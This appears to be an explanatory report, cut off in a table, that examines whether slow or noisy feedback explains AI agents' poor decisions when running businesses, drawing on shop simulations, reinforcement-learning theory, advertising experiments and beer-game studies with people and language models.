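# Slow Business Results and Instant Test Scores: Does Missing Feedback Explain AI Agents' Poor Economic Judgment?

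## What feedback an agent gets in a scored test and in a running business

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to pursue a goal over many steps. Since 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, have let agents run small real businesses. Some of the agents' decisions have been strange. In the first trial, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online. The agent said it would keep the request in mind and did not make the sale. That was an older model, but Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen online businesses that newer models ran in late 2026, and every one lost money. Yet the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in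 eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Missing feedback is one proposed reason for AI agents' poor economic judgment. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, while a shop's results come in over days or months and depend on much besides the shopkeeper. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its simulated online shop with "bounded tasks with immediate success criteria". The contrast has some merit, but "immediate" covers several different things. Following a single task of each kind from start to finish shows how they differ.

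### A coding task and a pricing decision, step by step

SWE-bench Verified is an older set of 500 programming tasks, each built on a real bug report from an open-source project. One report concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, which wrongly accepted usernames ending in a line break. The agent starts with the report and the project's code from before the fix. It finds the pattern that defines a valid username and changes the symbol at the end of it. It can then run a command that tests a bad username and read the output seconds later. If the edit broke something, the error message usually gives the file and line, and the agent edits again. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent describes this cycle, in which the model calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete.

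OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that after the agent stops, a separate program applies its change and runs tests the agent has never seen. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes, including those that failed on the old code and those that already passed. The researchers get the result, but the agent never does because its run is over.

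In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a year, starting with $500. To add a new drink, it finds a wholesaler through a web search and sends an email. In the original version of the simulation, which *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes in detail, the reply comes the next day and the goods arrive a few days after the order. The wholesaler charges for the whole order before the machine has sold one can. The agent gets the cans into the machine and sets a price. The next morning, a notice lists what customers bought. Card payments reach the account within a day, cash stays in the machine until the agent has it collected, and a $2 fee leaves the account every day regardless of sales.

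If the notice shows four cans sold at $2.50, the agent cannot tell whether $2.50 was a good price. The simulation calculated that number from a base level of sales for the drink, adjusted for price, weekday, month, weather and the variety of products in the machine, with random noise added. The agent sees only the total. The simulation's designers could work out what $2.00 or $3.00 would have brought in on the same day, but the agent can't, and neither can a real shopkeeper.

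Feedback takes longer to arrive in an online shop. In the simulation by Shi and colleagues, the merchant holds no stock and buys each item when a customer orders it, so it pays immediately. The item ships and arrives, the sale price becomes money owed to the shop, and the shop receives the money after a further delay. Some customers instead get a refund and keep the goods, so the shop loses the full purchase cost. The simulator determines each customer's response when the order is placed but hides it until the refund or bad review is due. The agent gets a turn every twelve simulated hours, so by the time a refund appears, it has made many more decisions and may have sold the same poor product to several more people.

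### Training, the run and the evaluation

Feedback can reach an agent in training, during the run, or through an evaluation, and it does different work in each.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. For mathematics and code, developers often use a verifiable reward, which a program can compute at once. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual reward for mathematics as a single number for the whole answer, 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. Training then makes answers like those that earned a 1 more likely. The model keeps what it learns this way in every later use.

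During a run, the model's weights normally stay fixed, so the agent can respond only to what is in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. An error message helps because it appears a few lines above the next attempt. Last month's sales help only if the scaffold (the prompts, tools, notes and procedures that developers build around a model to make it an agent) has recorded them and put them back in the context window. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper note-taking tools because the shop's full history would have overflowed the context window. The company did not train a model for shopkeeping in the first phase of the project or in the second, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers. The shop's losses could therefore affect the agent's later decisions only as text in its context window.

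Researchers compute the score after the run by looking at the state of the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The grader ignores that claim and checks the database for a reservation. The score can still change agents indirectly, because developers read it and then alter the prompts, the tools or the training of the next model.

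The agent never sees its score on a coding test, so the instant score cannot be what made its answer good. Error messages during the run and the many scored attempts in earlier training may have helped, but each explanation needs its own evidence. In one respect, the shop agent is better informed than the coding agent. Under the instructions in Andon Labs' simulation, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, and the agent can check its balance on any day. A coding agent cannot check its hidden tests this way. The merchant simulation also gives the agent information during the year, even though the formal reward is zero until the end, when the shop's net assets are added up. The agent can read its cash balance, fines and expected payments throughout.

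Instant scores have faults too. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. In one, the instructions specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. Models can also score well from memory. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the ID number of the Django username task, the model reproduced the correct fix from its training data. An agent that already knows the answer needs no feedback during the run, and inflated test scores may explain some of the gap between test and shop results.

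### Sparse, delayed, noisy and missing feedback

An outcome signal is information about how a decision turned out, such as a sale, a loss or a passed test. Business provides fewer good signals than programming does, for reasons that need different remedies.

Feedback is sparse when outcome signals arrive for only a few of many decisions. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on fifteen businesses that each ran for 77 hours in late 2026. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales, which is very little evidence for judging all its choices about what to offer, what to charge and how to find customers. Training researchers use the word more strictly. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) calls a reward sparse when it is zero at every step except the last. By that definition, a coding task is also sparse, because the agent makes dozens of searches and edits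 before it gets a single verdict. *VICT* (2026) notes that training methods often respond by giving every action in the attempt the same credit, including the useless ones. Models have still become very good at code, so sparsity alone cannot explain why a business fails. It probably matters that a developer can run the same coding task many times and compare the attempts, while a business cannot rerun a month to compare different choices.

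Delayed feedback arrives long after the decision, with other decisions in between. The refund in the online shop is the standard case. The agent may have chosen a bad supplier three weeks ago and changed the price twice since then, and now it has an angry customer. Working out which decision caused the result is called credit assignment, and delay makes it harder even when the result is clear.

Feedback is noisy when it depends heavily on chance or on causes other than the decision. In the merchant simulation, expected orders are proportional to the price divided by a reference price, raised to the power of minus the product's elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers react to price. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% price rise multiplies expected orders by 1.1 to the power of −2, or about 0.83. A product that sold ten units a day on average will now sell a little over eight. But the simulation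 draws the actual number at random, and with an average of ten the typical daily swing is about three, so the day after the price rise may well have the week's highest sales.

Some mistakes produce no feedback at all. The agent that passed up $100 for the Irn-Bru recorded no loss, because no sale took place. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated shop, contains a less obvious case. Some agents accept a supplier's first price when further bargaining would have lowered it. The order goes through, and the accounts don't show the discount the agent gave up. The researchers can detect the error only because they know the supplier's rules. Faster or more detailed sales reports would not help, because somebody has to estimate what the other choice would have earned.

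### The feedback explanation and its rivals

The feedback explanation holds that agents judge badly in business because clear, timely consequences are absent. In one version, an agent would correct itself during the run if it could see how its decisions turned out. In the other, the problem comes from training, because models have practised on problems with quick, checkable answers and hardly at all on running a business. This second version fits a more general claim by Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. People who hold it already agree with much of the opposing view, since they accept that the fault is by now in the model.

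According to the model explanation, the fault lies in the model's abilities or trained habits and would remain with better feedback. The weak ability could be reasoning, but a system that can fix bugs in Django can easily subtract 15 from 100, so the weakness would have to be in noticing that a profit is on offer. The habit could be eagerness to please. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness led its agents to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That would explain the discounts and giveaways. It is harder to reconcile with the Irn-Bru case, because an agent eager to please the customer would have ordered the drink.

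Two other explanations concern the scaffold as much as the model. The first is that the agent may lose track of what it has learned. Backlund and Petersson tested a simple form of this idea in early 2025 with agents that could see only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history. They found no clear link between when the window filled up and when a run went wrong, which counts against a full window as the cause. A subtler memory failure is still possible, since their best-performing model wrote a long summary every day and never looked one up. The second explanation is that the tools may be poor. In Anthropic's project, the agent could not always see what it had paid for its stock until the second phase. A purchase cost is available before the decision, so it is not an outcome signal, and an agent that stops selling at a loss once it can see its costs has not learned from feedback.

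The table gives what each view predicts. The last column supposes that researchers improve the feedback during the run and leave the rest alone.

| Explanation | A first mistake | The same mistake again | When feedback improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor feedback in the run | Likely where only experience could reveal the right choice | Continues while results are late or unclear, stops soon after a clear one | Better decisions, starting after the new results arrive |
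| Poor feedback in training | Likely even with all the facts at hand | Likely even after a clear loss | Little change until developers train on business results |
| Weak reasoning | Likely, and more so in complicated cases | Recurs in similar problems | Small gain; a stronger model does better on the same feedback |
| Eagerness to please | Likely when a person asks for something, rare otherwise | Returns with the next request, even after the agent has admitted the error | Little change; strict rules or different training help |
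| Lost memory | No special reason to expect one | Returns once the lesson has dropped out of view | Short-lived gain unless notes carry it forward |
| Poor tools | Likely where a needed fact is hard to get | Continues until the tool changes | Little change; a better tool helps at the very next decision |

Timing is one of the main ways to tell these views apart. If an agent improves at its first decision after a change, before any new result has come in, the improvement did not come from learning from results. If it repeats an error right after a clear loss that is still in its context window, that is evidence against the first version of the feedback explanation.

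Other patterns are harder to interpret. An agent that forgets everything will gain nothing from excellent feedback, so a failure to improve does not rule out missing feedback as a problem. A stronger model may learn more from the same noisy sales figures, which would be consistent with both explanations. "Better feedback" also often means a proxy target, which is a quick, measurable substitute for the result that matters, such as weekly sales for yearly profit. An agent can raise weekly sales by selling below cost, so faster feedback can lead to worse judgment.

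By this standard, the Irn-Bru refusal gives the first version little support. The customer had named a price and the agent could have used its search tool to find the cost, so it didn't need a record of past sales to see the profit. The missing signal could explain a second refusal of the same kind, since nothing in the shop's accounts would have shown that the first was a mistake.

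## Theory: why late, rare and noisy results teach so little

Most business decisions, unlike a refused sale, produce a result, but an agent may still learn little from it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through rewards, gives the most exact explanation. Researchers developed it for programs that adjust themselves as rewards come in, which a language model running a shop does not do. The arithmetic still applies, because twenty noisy sales figures contain the same evidence whether a training method or an agent reading its own notes interprets them.

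### Discounting and credit

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, divides an agent's activity into steps. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, which may be zero. The return is the sum of all the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.004%. A $1,000 refund that far ahead would count as about four cents in today's decision.

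The designer chooses the discount, and at 0.9999 the same refund would count as about $905. The result also depends on what counts as a step. In the merchant simulation the agent gets two turns a day, so a refund three weeks away is 42 turns away and keeps about two thirds of its value even at 0.99. If every web search and email is a step, those three weeks could easily contain more than a thousand steps.

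If γ is set to 1, a result at the end of the year counts in full, but the agent still has to find out which of its decisions produced it. Marvin Minsky described this credit assignment problem in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience.

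One common measure of that influence compares two averages. Suppose a shop with 40 cans left on a Thursday earns $60 on average over the following week, but $66 when the agent starts by raising the price. The price rise has an "advantage" of $6. Because both figures are averages of returns, the agent must have been in much the same position many times, sometimes raising the price and sometimes not. A shop collects such examples slowly, because it gets only one Thursday a week and each is slightly different.

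Delay makes this harder by putting more decisions between the cause and the result. Some early actions pay off only if later ones go well. Picking up a key, for example, helps only if the agent later opens the door. In other cases, such as the refunds in the merchant simulation, nothing the agent does in the meantime affects the result. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that most credit assignment methods treat recent actions as more likely causes, so here they would attribute the refunds to any price changes made since the order.

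Delay does much less harm when the learner knows which decision each result belongs to. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) analysed this case in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. They measured the harm as regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single choice would have earned over the same period. If the odds stay the same, delay adds only a limited amount of regret. A shop whose refunds take 30 days learns nothing from them in the first month, then learns at the normal rate, a month behind. If conditions can change arbitrarily, the extra regret grows with the length of the run, according to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025). A refund on a numbered order can be matched to a particular sale, but a disappointing quarterly profit doesn't show which decisions caused it, and the market may have changed since they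 were made.

### One score for a thousand decisions

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a simulated year and sees only the final bank balance. Each decision moves the balance by a random amount with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of $1. Many of these movements cancel out, so the final balance has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about $32. To learn whether one choice was worth an extra dollar, the agent has to detect a $1 difference against $32 of noise. The number of trials this takes grows with the square of the noise, so the agent would need a thousand times as many years as one that could see the result of each decision separately.

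Language models face this problem in training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a set-up for software tasks in which attempts averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If every action gets equal credit for the result, and a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, dozens of correct calls are blamed too. This crude method can still work because the undeserved blame averages out over many attempts.

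A program can, in principle, learn from a single final score per attempt. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, showed that it can learn efficiently from one "good" or "bad" label per attempt if the labels follow a suitable statistical pattern. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, showed that efficient learning is also possible in a much wider class of problems, where the experience required grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d features of the situation. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² if the learner sees a reward at each step, but exponentially in d if it sees only the total. Even the positive results assume that the learner can start again after each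 attempt, which a business cannot do.

Much of the research on credit assignment tries to learn more from each attempt. The simplest approach, the Monte Carlo method, averages the complete returns that followed each choice, so later chance events also affect the estimate. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced a way to assign credit before the final result arrives. The program learns a value function, which predicts the return from any situation, and assigns credit according to changes in that prediction. If a shop expects to earn $200 this month and a new supplier contract raises the forecast to $230, the contract immediately gets $30 of credit. These estimates fluctuate less than Monte Carlo estimates, but their accuracy depends on the forecast. For language models, a value function is also expensive to train and especially hard to learn from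 sparse rewards, according to *GraphHCA* (2026).

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that delay makes both temporal-difference learning and the Monte Carlo method worse. The number of updates that temporal-difference learning needs to correct a wrong forecast can grow exponentially with the delay, and so can the number of Monte Carlo estimates that one late reward disturbs. Their remedy was to move the reward earlier. A neural network is trained on finished attempts to predict the final return at every step. Wherever the prediction jumps, the program gives the size of the jump as an immediate reward. It adds any remaining error at the end, so the total reward and the best way to behave stay the same.

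In one example, a small business repairs and sells pocket watches, and its owner wants to know whether one brand is worth repairing. Delivery costs come later and depend partly on the weather. A network trained on past deliveries can estimate how much bad weather added to the cost and subtract it. This leaves the cost of delivering that brand, which the owner can then estimate from fewer repairs.

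On artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning. Its gain on 52 Atari video games was modest, with higher final scores than the standard method on 29 and lower scores on 23, though it did considerably better on games with long delays, such as Bowling. RUDDER's network can also assign rewards to actions that had no effect. Researchers have since tried simpler schemes. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the final return equally among all the steps. For language models alone, Zhang counts 56 credit assignment methods from January 2024 to July 2026. These methods find patterns across many attempts. RUDDER trained on 200 million frames of each game, but a new shop has no comparable record of past years to learn from.

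### How long a price test takes

An agent may learn little from a noisy result, even one that arrives the next morning. Suppose an invented shop pays $1.50 for a can of drink and sells an average of 10 cans a day at $2.50, or 9 at $2.95. Daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events such as customers arriving. The standard deviation of this distribution is the square root of its average. At $2.50 that is √10, or about 3.2 cans, which is about three times the one-can difference the agent is trying to detect.

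Suppose the agent tries each price for n days and compares the two averages. The variance of the gap between them is the sum of the two daily variances divided by n, and its square root is the standard error. At 5% significance, the agent accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, which means ignoring any gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. At 80% power, it catches a real difference four times out of five, for which the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The true gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

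n = 2.80² × (variance at $2.50 + variance at $2.95) ÷ (difference between the averages)²

The agent can apply this to cans sold or to profit. The profit per can is $1.00 at the lower price and $1.45 at the higher one. Converting sales to profit multiplies the variance by the square of the profit per can, so the variance at $2.95 becomes 1.45² × 9, or 18.92.

| | Cans sold per day | Profit per day |
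|---|---|---|
| Average at $2.50 | 10 | $10.00 |
| Average at $2.95 | 9 | $13.05 |
| Difference | 1 | $3.05 |
| Sum of the variances | 10 + 9 = 19 | 10 + 18.92 = 28.92 |
| Days needed at each price | 2.80² × 19 ÷ 1² ≈ 149 | 2.80² × 28.92 ÷ 3.05² ≈ 24 |

Comparing sales takes about ten months in total, while comparing profits takes about seven weeks. Profit is quicker because most of the gain comes from the extra 45 cents per can, which the agent knows exactly. An agent that uses cans sold as its proxy target waits six times as long and then picks the wrong price, because the better price sells fewer cans.

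Judging sooner is risky because after one day at each price, the worse price shows the higher profit 28% of the time. After three days at each, this still happens about one time in six, and the fifteen online businesses of late 2026 had little more than three days in total. A shop with ten times as many customers would need a tenth of the days. If the difference in profit were half as large, with the same noise, the test would take four times as long.

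Learning from sales is harder in real shops than this calculation suggests, because results on different days are not independent. A heatwave or a school holiday affects several days in a row, so the agent should alternate the prices instead of testing one in June and the other in July. More days may also help less than the formula implies. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), which covers tests that show different users different versions of a website, uses a model in which part of the variance persists over time.

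### What large advertisers can measure

Even big companies, which have far more data than a vending machine, struggle to learn whether their advertising is profitable. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together had spent $2.8 million on the ads. Most of the campaigns reached millions of people, but the typical experiment's 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. A company might learn, for instance, only that its return was somewhere between a loss of 40% and a profit of 60%.

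Their 2013 working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, describes a representative campaign. The ads cost $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each dollar of sales as gross profit. For a healthy return of 25%, the campaign must raise sales by $0.35 per person. Average sales are $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. By the formula from the price test, showing that such a campaign had any effect takes about 720,000 people in each of two groups, one that sees the ads and one that does not. Telling a 25% return from breaking even means detecting a difference of $0.07 in sales per person, which takes 25 times as many people, or about 18 million in each group.

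Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish reliably between a 50% return and no return. Existing sales records can't replace an experiment, because advertisers aim their ads at likely buyers, who would have bought more anyway. Lewis and Rao also discuss an experiment at eBay by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, who estimated that the company was losing 68% of what it spent on ads for general search terms. The margin of error included a modest profit, and the company had not known whether the ads made or lost money.

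Poor feedback can therefore lead capable people to spend money badly for years, which somewhat supports the feedback explanation. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. For a small shop, an ad that pays for itself has to raise sales by a larger percentage, which is easier to detect. Measuring a seven-cent effect is also much harder than the problems on which AI shopkeepers have failed most strikingly.

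### Offers that leave nothing in the ledger

Some decisions would remain hard to learn from even if sales were perfectly steady. A shopkeeper, for example, sees only how a product sold at the price charged, not how it would have sold at other prices. Researchers study such decisions as bandit problems, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, one at a time, and sees only what the chosen machine pays. Joulani and colleagues contrast this with full information, in which the learner also sees what the other options would have paid. An investor has close to full information, since anyone can look up the price of a share they did not buy.

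The Irn-Bru order would have earned about $85 before delivery costs. Refusing it adds nothing to the ledger but raises regret, in the technical sense, by that amount. Ten such refusals would raise regret by about $850 and still leave the ledger blank.

Bandit algorithms deal with this by exploring, or sometimes choosing an option that looks worse to see what it earns. An agent that does not explore can keep rejecting a good option. For example, a type of special order might earn $30 two times out of three and lose $30 otherwise, for an average profit of $10. One agent in three will lose money on its first such order. If it then refuses all later ones, it never sees the results that would correct its mistake. By contrast, an agent that keeps accepting bad orders sees a new loss each time, provided it knows its costs. Missing feedback should therefore make agents too cautious. That fits the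 refusal of the Irn-Bru order, but it does not explain why agents sell goods below cost.

Longer records do not always solve the problem. Zhang proves that a log of situations, actions and results can fail to show even whether an action helped or did harm. For example, a shop's agent might charge a high price on every busy day and a low price on every quiet day, and do well every day. If the log does not record which days were busy, it cannot show which price is better on average. The high price is better if the low price would have failed on busy days and either price would have worked on quiet ones. It is worse if the high price would have failed on quiet days and either price would have worked on busy ones. Both possibilities fit the log, however many days it covers. The agent could find out by choosing the price at random on some days, though a few of those days might go badly.

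### Decisions that need no trial

This theory is about learning from results, but some business decisions do not require them. An agent that knows a can costs $1.50 does not need sales figures to see that selling it for $1.20 loses money.

Many other decisions can be partly calculated in advance. In the price test, the agent can work out that raising the price to $2.95 will increase profit unless sales fall below 6.9 cans a day, a drop of 31%. That would take an elasticity above about 2.2. If the agent has good reason to think its customers are less sensitive to price than that, it can raise the price on the first day and use the sales figures as a check. Sutton and Barto's textbook allows for such prior knowledge in the behaviour and expectations a learner starts with. A language model trained on many texts about business starts with a great deal of it. If the model gets such a calculation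 wrong on its first day, with the relevant numbers in its context window, late or noisy sales results cannot be the cause, though its abilities or training may be.

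## Laboratory experiments: people and models given different feedback

People who have all the relevant numbers also make expensive mistakes when the results of their decisions arrive late. The best-known demonstration is the beer distribution game, a management exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that teachers have used since about 1960. Four players run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player decides only how much beer to order from the next link in the chain. Researchers have since given the same game to language models, which allows a fairly direct comparison with people.

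### The beer game, week by week

In the version Sterman (1987) used in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, each player starts with 12 cases of beer. Every week, the player receives beer from the supplier, fills the incoming order as far as the stock allows, writes down the remaining stock or backlog, and places a new order. That order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50, and a case the player owes but cannot deliver costs $1. The team with the lowest total cost wins a small pot of money.

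Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week from week 5 until the end. Only the retailer sees this change, and the players are not allowed to talk to each other.

The table shows how an ordinary-looking ordering rule goes wrong in a hypothetical beer shop. The supplier never runs out, orders arrive after three weeks, and demand has just doubled from four cases a week to eight. The shopkeeper wants 12 cases in stock. Under the first rule, the shopkeeper orders eight cases a week plus however many the stock is short of 12. Under the second, the shopkeeper also counts the beer already on its way and orders enough to keep deliveries at eight cases a week.

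| Week | Order, ignoring beer on its way | Stock | Order, counting beer on its way | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

Under the first rule, the shopkeeper orders the missing cases again every week until they arrive. When the first larger delivery comes in week 4, another 36 cases are already on order. The shop ends up with far too much beer, so the shopkeeper stops ordering for four weeks, and the stock runs out again in week 12. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet.

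Sterman described the players' behaviour with a formula:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. α (alpha) is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to correct at once, and β (beta) is the weight the player gives to beer on order. Costs are lowest when both are 1, as in the table's second rule. The first rule has a β of 0. Sterman estimated these values for 44 players in 11 teams, including students, managers and senior executives. The average β was 0.34, so players on average counted only about a third of the beer on order. Five players counted more than two thirds.

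The teams' costs averaged $2,028, compared with $204 for a computer that used the same formula with the best settings and only the information the players had. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases on average, though customers never bought more than eight. The real difference in cost may be a little larger, because Sterman dropped games with bookkeeping errors, and the most expensive games tended to have more errors.

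These players got feedback every week from record sheets showing their own stock and orders, and customer demand changed only once. After the game, Sterman asked them to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew demand rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. They had blamed customers for swings that their own team's orders had caused. A player who believes this will try to forecast demand better next time and may go on reordering beer that is already on its way.

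Orders still swing when players know much more about demand. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006), all players were told how likely each level of customer demand was. Their orders still varied more further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Letting players see each other's stock reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Delay can therefore make capable people do about ten times worse than a simple rule. That supports the feedback explanation less than it may seem, because the players knew what they had ordered and could have subtracted it in the first week.

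### What helps people learn

Other experiments varied the delay. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) asked people to control a stock when their decisions also had a side effect, and varied the side effect's strength and delay. A shop has a similar problem if a discount clears its shelves today but makes customers expect lower prices next month. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) studied the same kind of problem. Many experiments on such tasks have found that people do worse as delays grow.

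In these tasks, though, a longer delay both postpones feedback and makes the problem harder, because the player has to keep track of more actions that haven't taken effect yet. If the beer took six weeks to arrive instead of three, the shopkeeper in the table would need twice as much beer on order. An experiment that changes the delivery time therefore cannot show how much of the drop in performance comes from late information.

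Seeing more results may not help people much either. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* describes an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that information about outcomes did not improve performance in tasks like this. People did best when they received "cognitive feedback", which helps them understand how the parts of a task affect each other, and second best when they received guidance in advance. In the beer game, cognitive feedback would be a note telling the player that 36 cases are on the way and will overfill the warehouse.

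Robin Hogarth, a psychologist, drew a wider distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and absent or biased in a wicked one. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment, because tomorrow's weather will show whether today's forecast was right. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later called an environment kind if the setting in which people learn closely matches the one in which they use what they have learned, and wicked if it doesn't.

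By the older definition, the refusal of $100 for Irn-Bru happened in a wicked environment because no feedback ever arrived. The newer definition also covers a mismatch between training and the task, so a model trained on programming tasks is in a wicked environment when it runs a shop, even if the shop reports its profit every minute. Faster reports would not fix the mismatch, although they might help the agent notice it.

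### Language models in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each of the four roles to a separate copy of a language model. Each week's prompt listed the agent's stock, backlog, latest incoming order, last order and last delivery, along with the costs and delays. The researchers compared the models with student teams at Georgia Tech who had played the same 20-week game. They also tested a version that showed all four agents the current customer demand and another that limited how much each agent could spend. The table gives the average total cost.

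| Player | Standard game | Current customer demand shown | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | 708 |
| Student teams | 3,207 | Not reported | Not reported |

The three newer models spent less on average than the students, but four very expensive games out of eleven pulled the students' average up. The median student team spent 1,735, and seven of the eleven teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's average. The small Qwen model did much better, and only one student team spent less than its average of 728 over 20 weeks. That is still a lot, because Sterman's simple rule cost $204 over 36 weeks of what looks like nearly the same game.

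Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70% while the feedback stayed the same. This favours the model explanation, though the experiment does not show which ability made the difference. Long and colleagues credit better reasoning. However, they call the best model Qwen-3 4B in their text but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in their table of 20-week results. If the table is right, their best result came from a model with no special training in step-by-step reasoning, the ability they consider most important.

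Like people, language models seem to make the basic mistake of not counting all the goods on order. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites earlier work that found this, and Long and colleagues list it among their agents' errors, along with overreacting to backlogs. Giving the agents information about the goods on order helped little and often made the swings worse.

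In one version of the experiment, there was almost nothing to learn. Customers bought exactly four cases every week, so a chain that started in balance could stay there if everyone kept ordering four. The small Qwen model's orders still varied widely between identical runs, especially near the factory. They varied even when the researchers asked the model for 10 or 100 answers each week and used the most common one, which suggests that the fault was in how the model approached the problem rather than in an occasional unlucky answer. Late feedback can't explain why an agent departs from balance, but it can explain why the error then spreads. One excessive order empties the supplier's stock, and weeks later the supplier overreacts in turn.

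Long and colleagues also conclude that agents do not become more reliable just by making repeated decisions and seeing the costs. Their evidence is that orders differed more between runs as the weeks passed. This is weaker than it sounds, because small early differences would build up in the same way even if each agent followed a fixed rule. Testing whether agents learn would require checking whether an agent handles the same situation better in week 20 than in week 5.

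Training on costs had a much larger effect. The researchers had the small Qwen model play many simulated games with random demand and adjusted it so that decisions leading to lower costs became more likely. When they tested it on the standard demand pattern over 25 weeks, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its highest cost in 30 games fell from 2,847 to 1,353. The most effective reward scored each order only by the costs that followed it, so earlier mistakes did not lower the order's score. The improvement supports the version of the feedback explanation that concerns training. The researchers also trained four separate models, one for each role, on that role's own costs, but these did worse than the untrained model. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs information about costs across the whole chain. But the successful reward also used each role's own costs, so the advantage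 may have come from training one shared model on the experience of all four roles.

### Adding feedback to the prompt

In the beer game, the agents saw their stock every week in every condition. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) varied the feedback more directly in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*. They placed two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in a simple grid world, where each had up to 100 moves per attempt to reach a green square. They ran 100 attempts under each condition, adding one kind of information at a time. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and each condition includes the information from the rows above it.

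| Information in the prompt | Llama, 5×5 grid | Llama, 16×16 grid | Llama, 9×9 grid with wall | Qwen, 5×5 grid | Qwen, 16×16 grid | Qwen, 9×9 grid with wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and current position | 98 | 98 | 31 | 80 | 100 | 29 |
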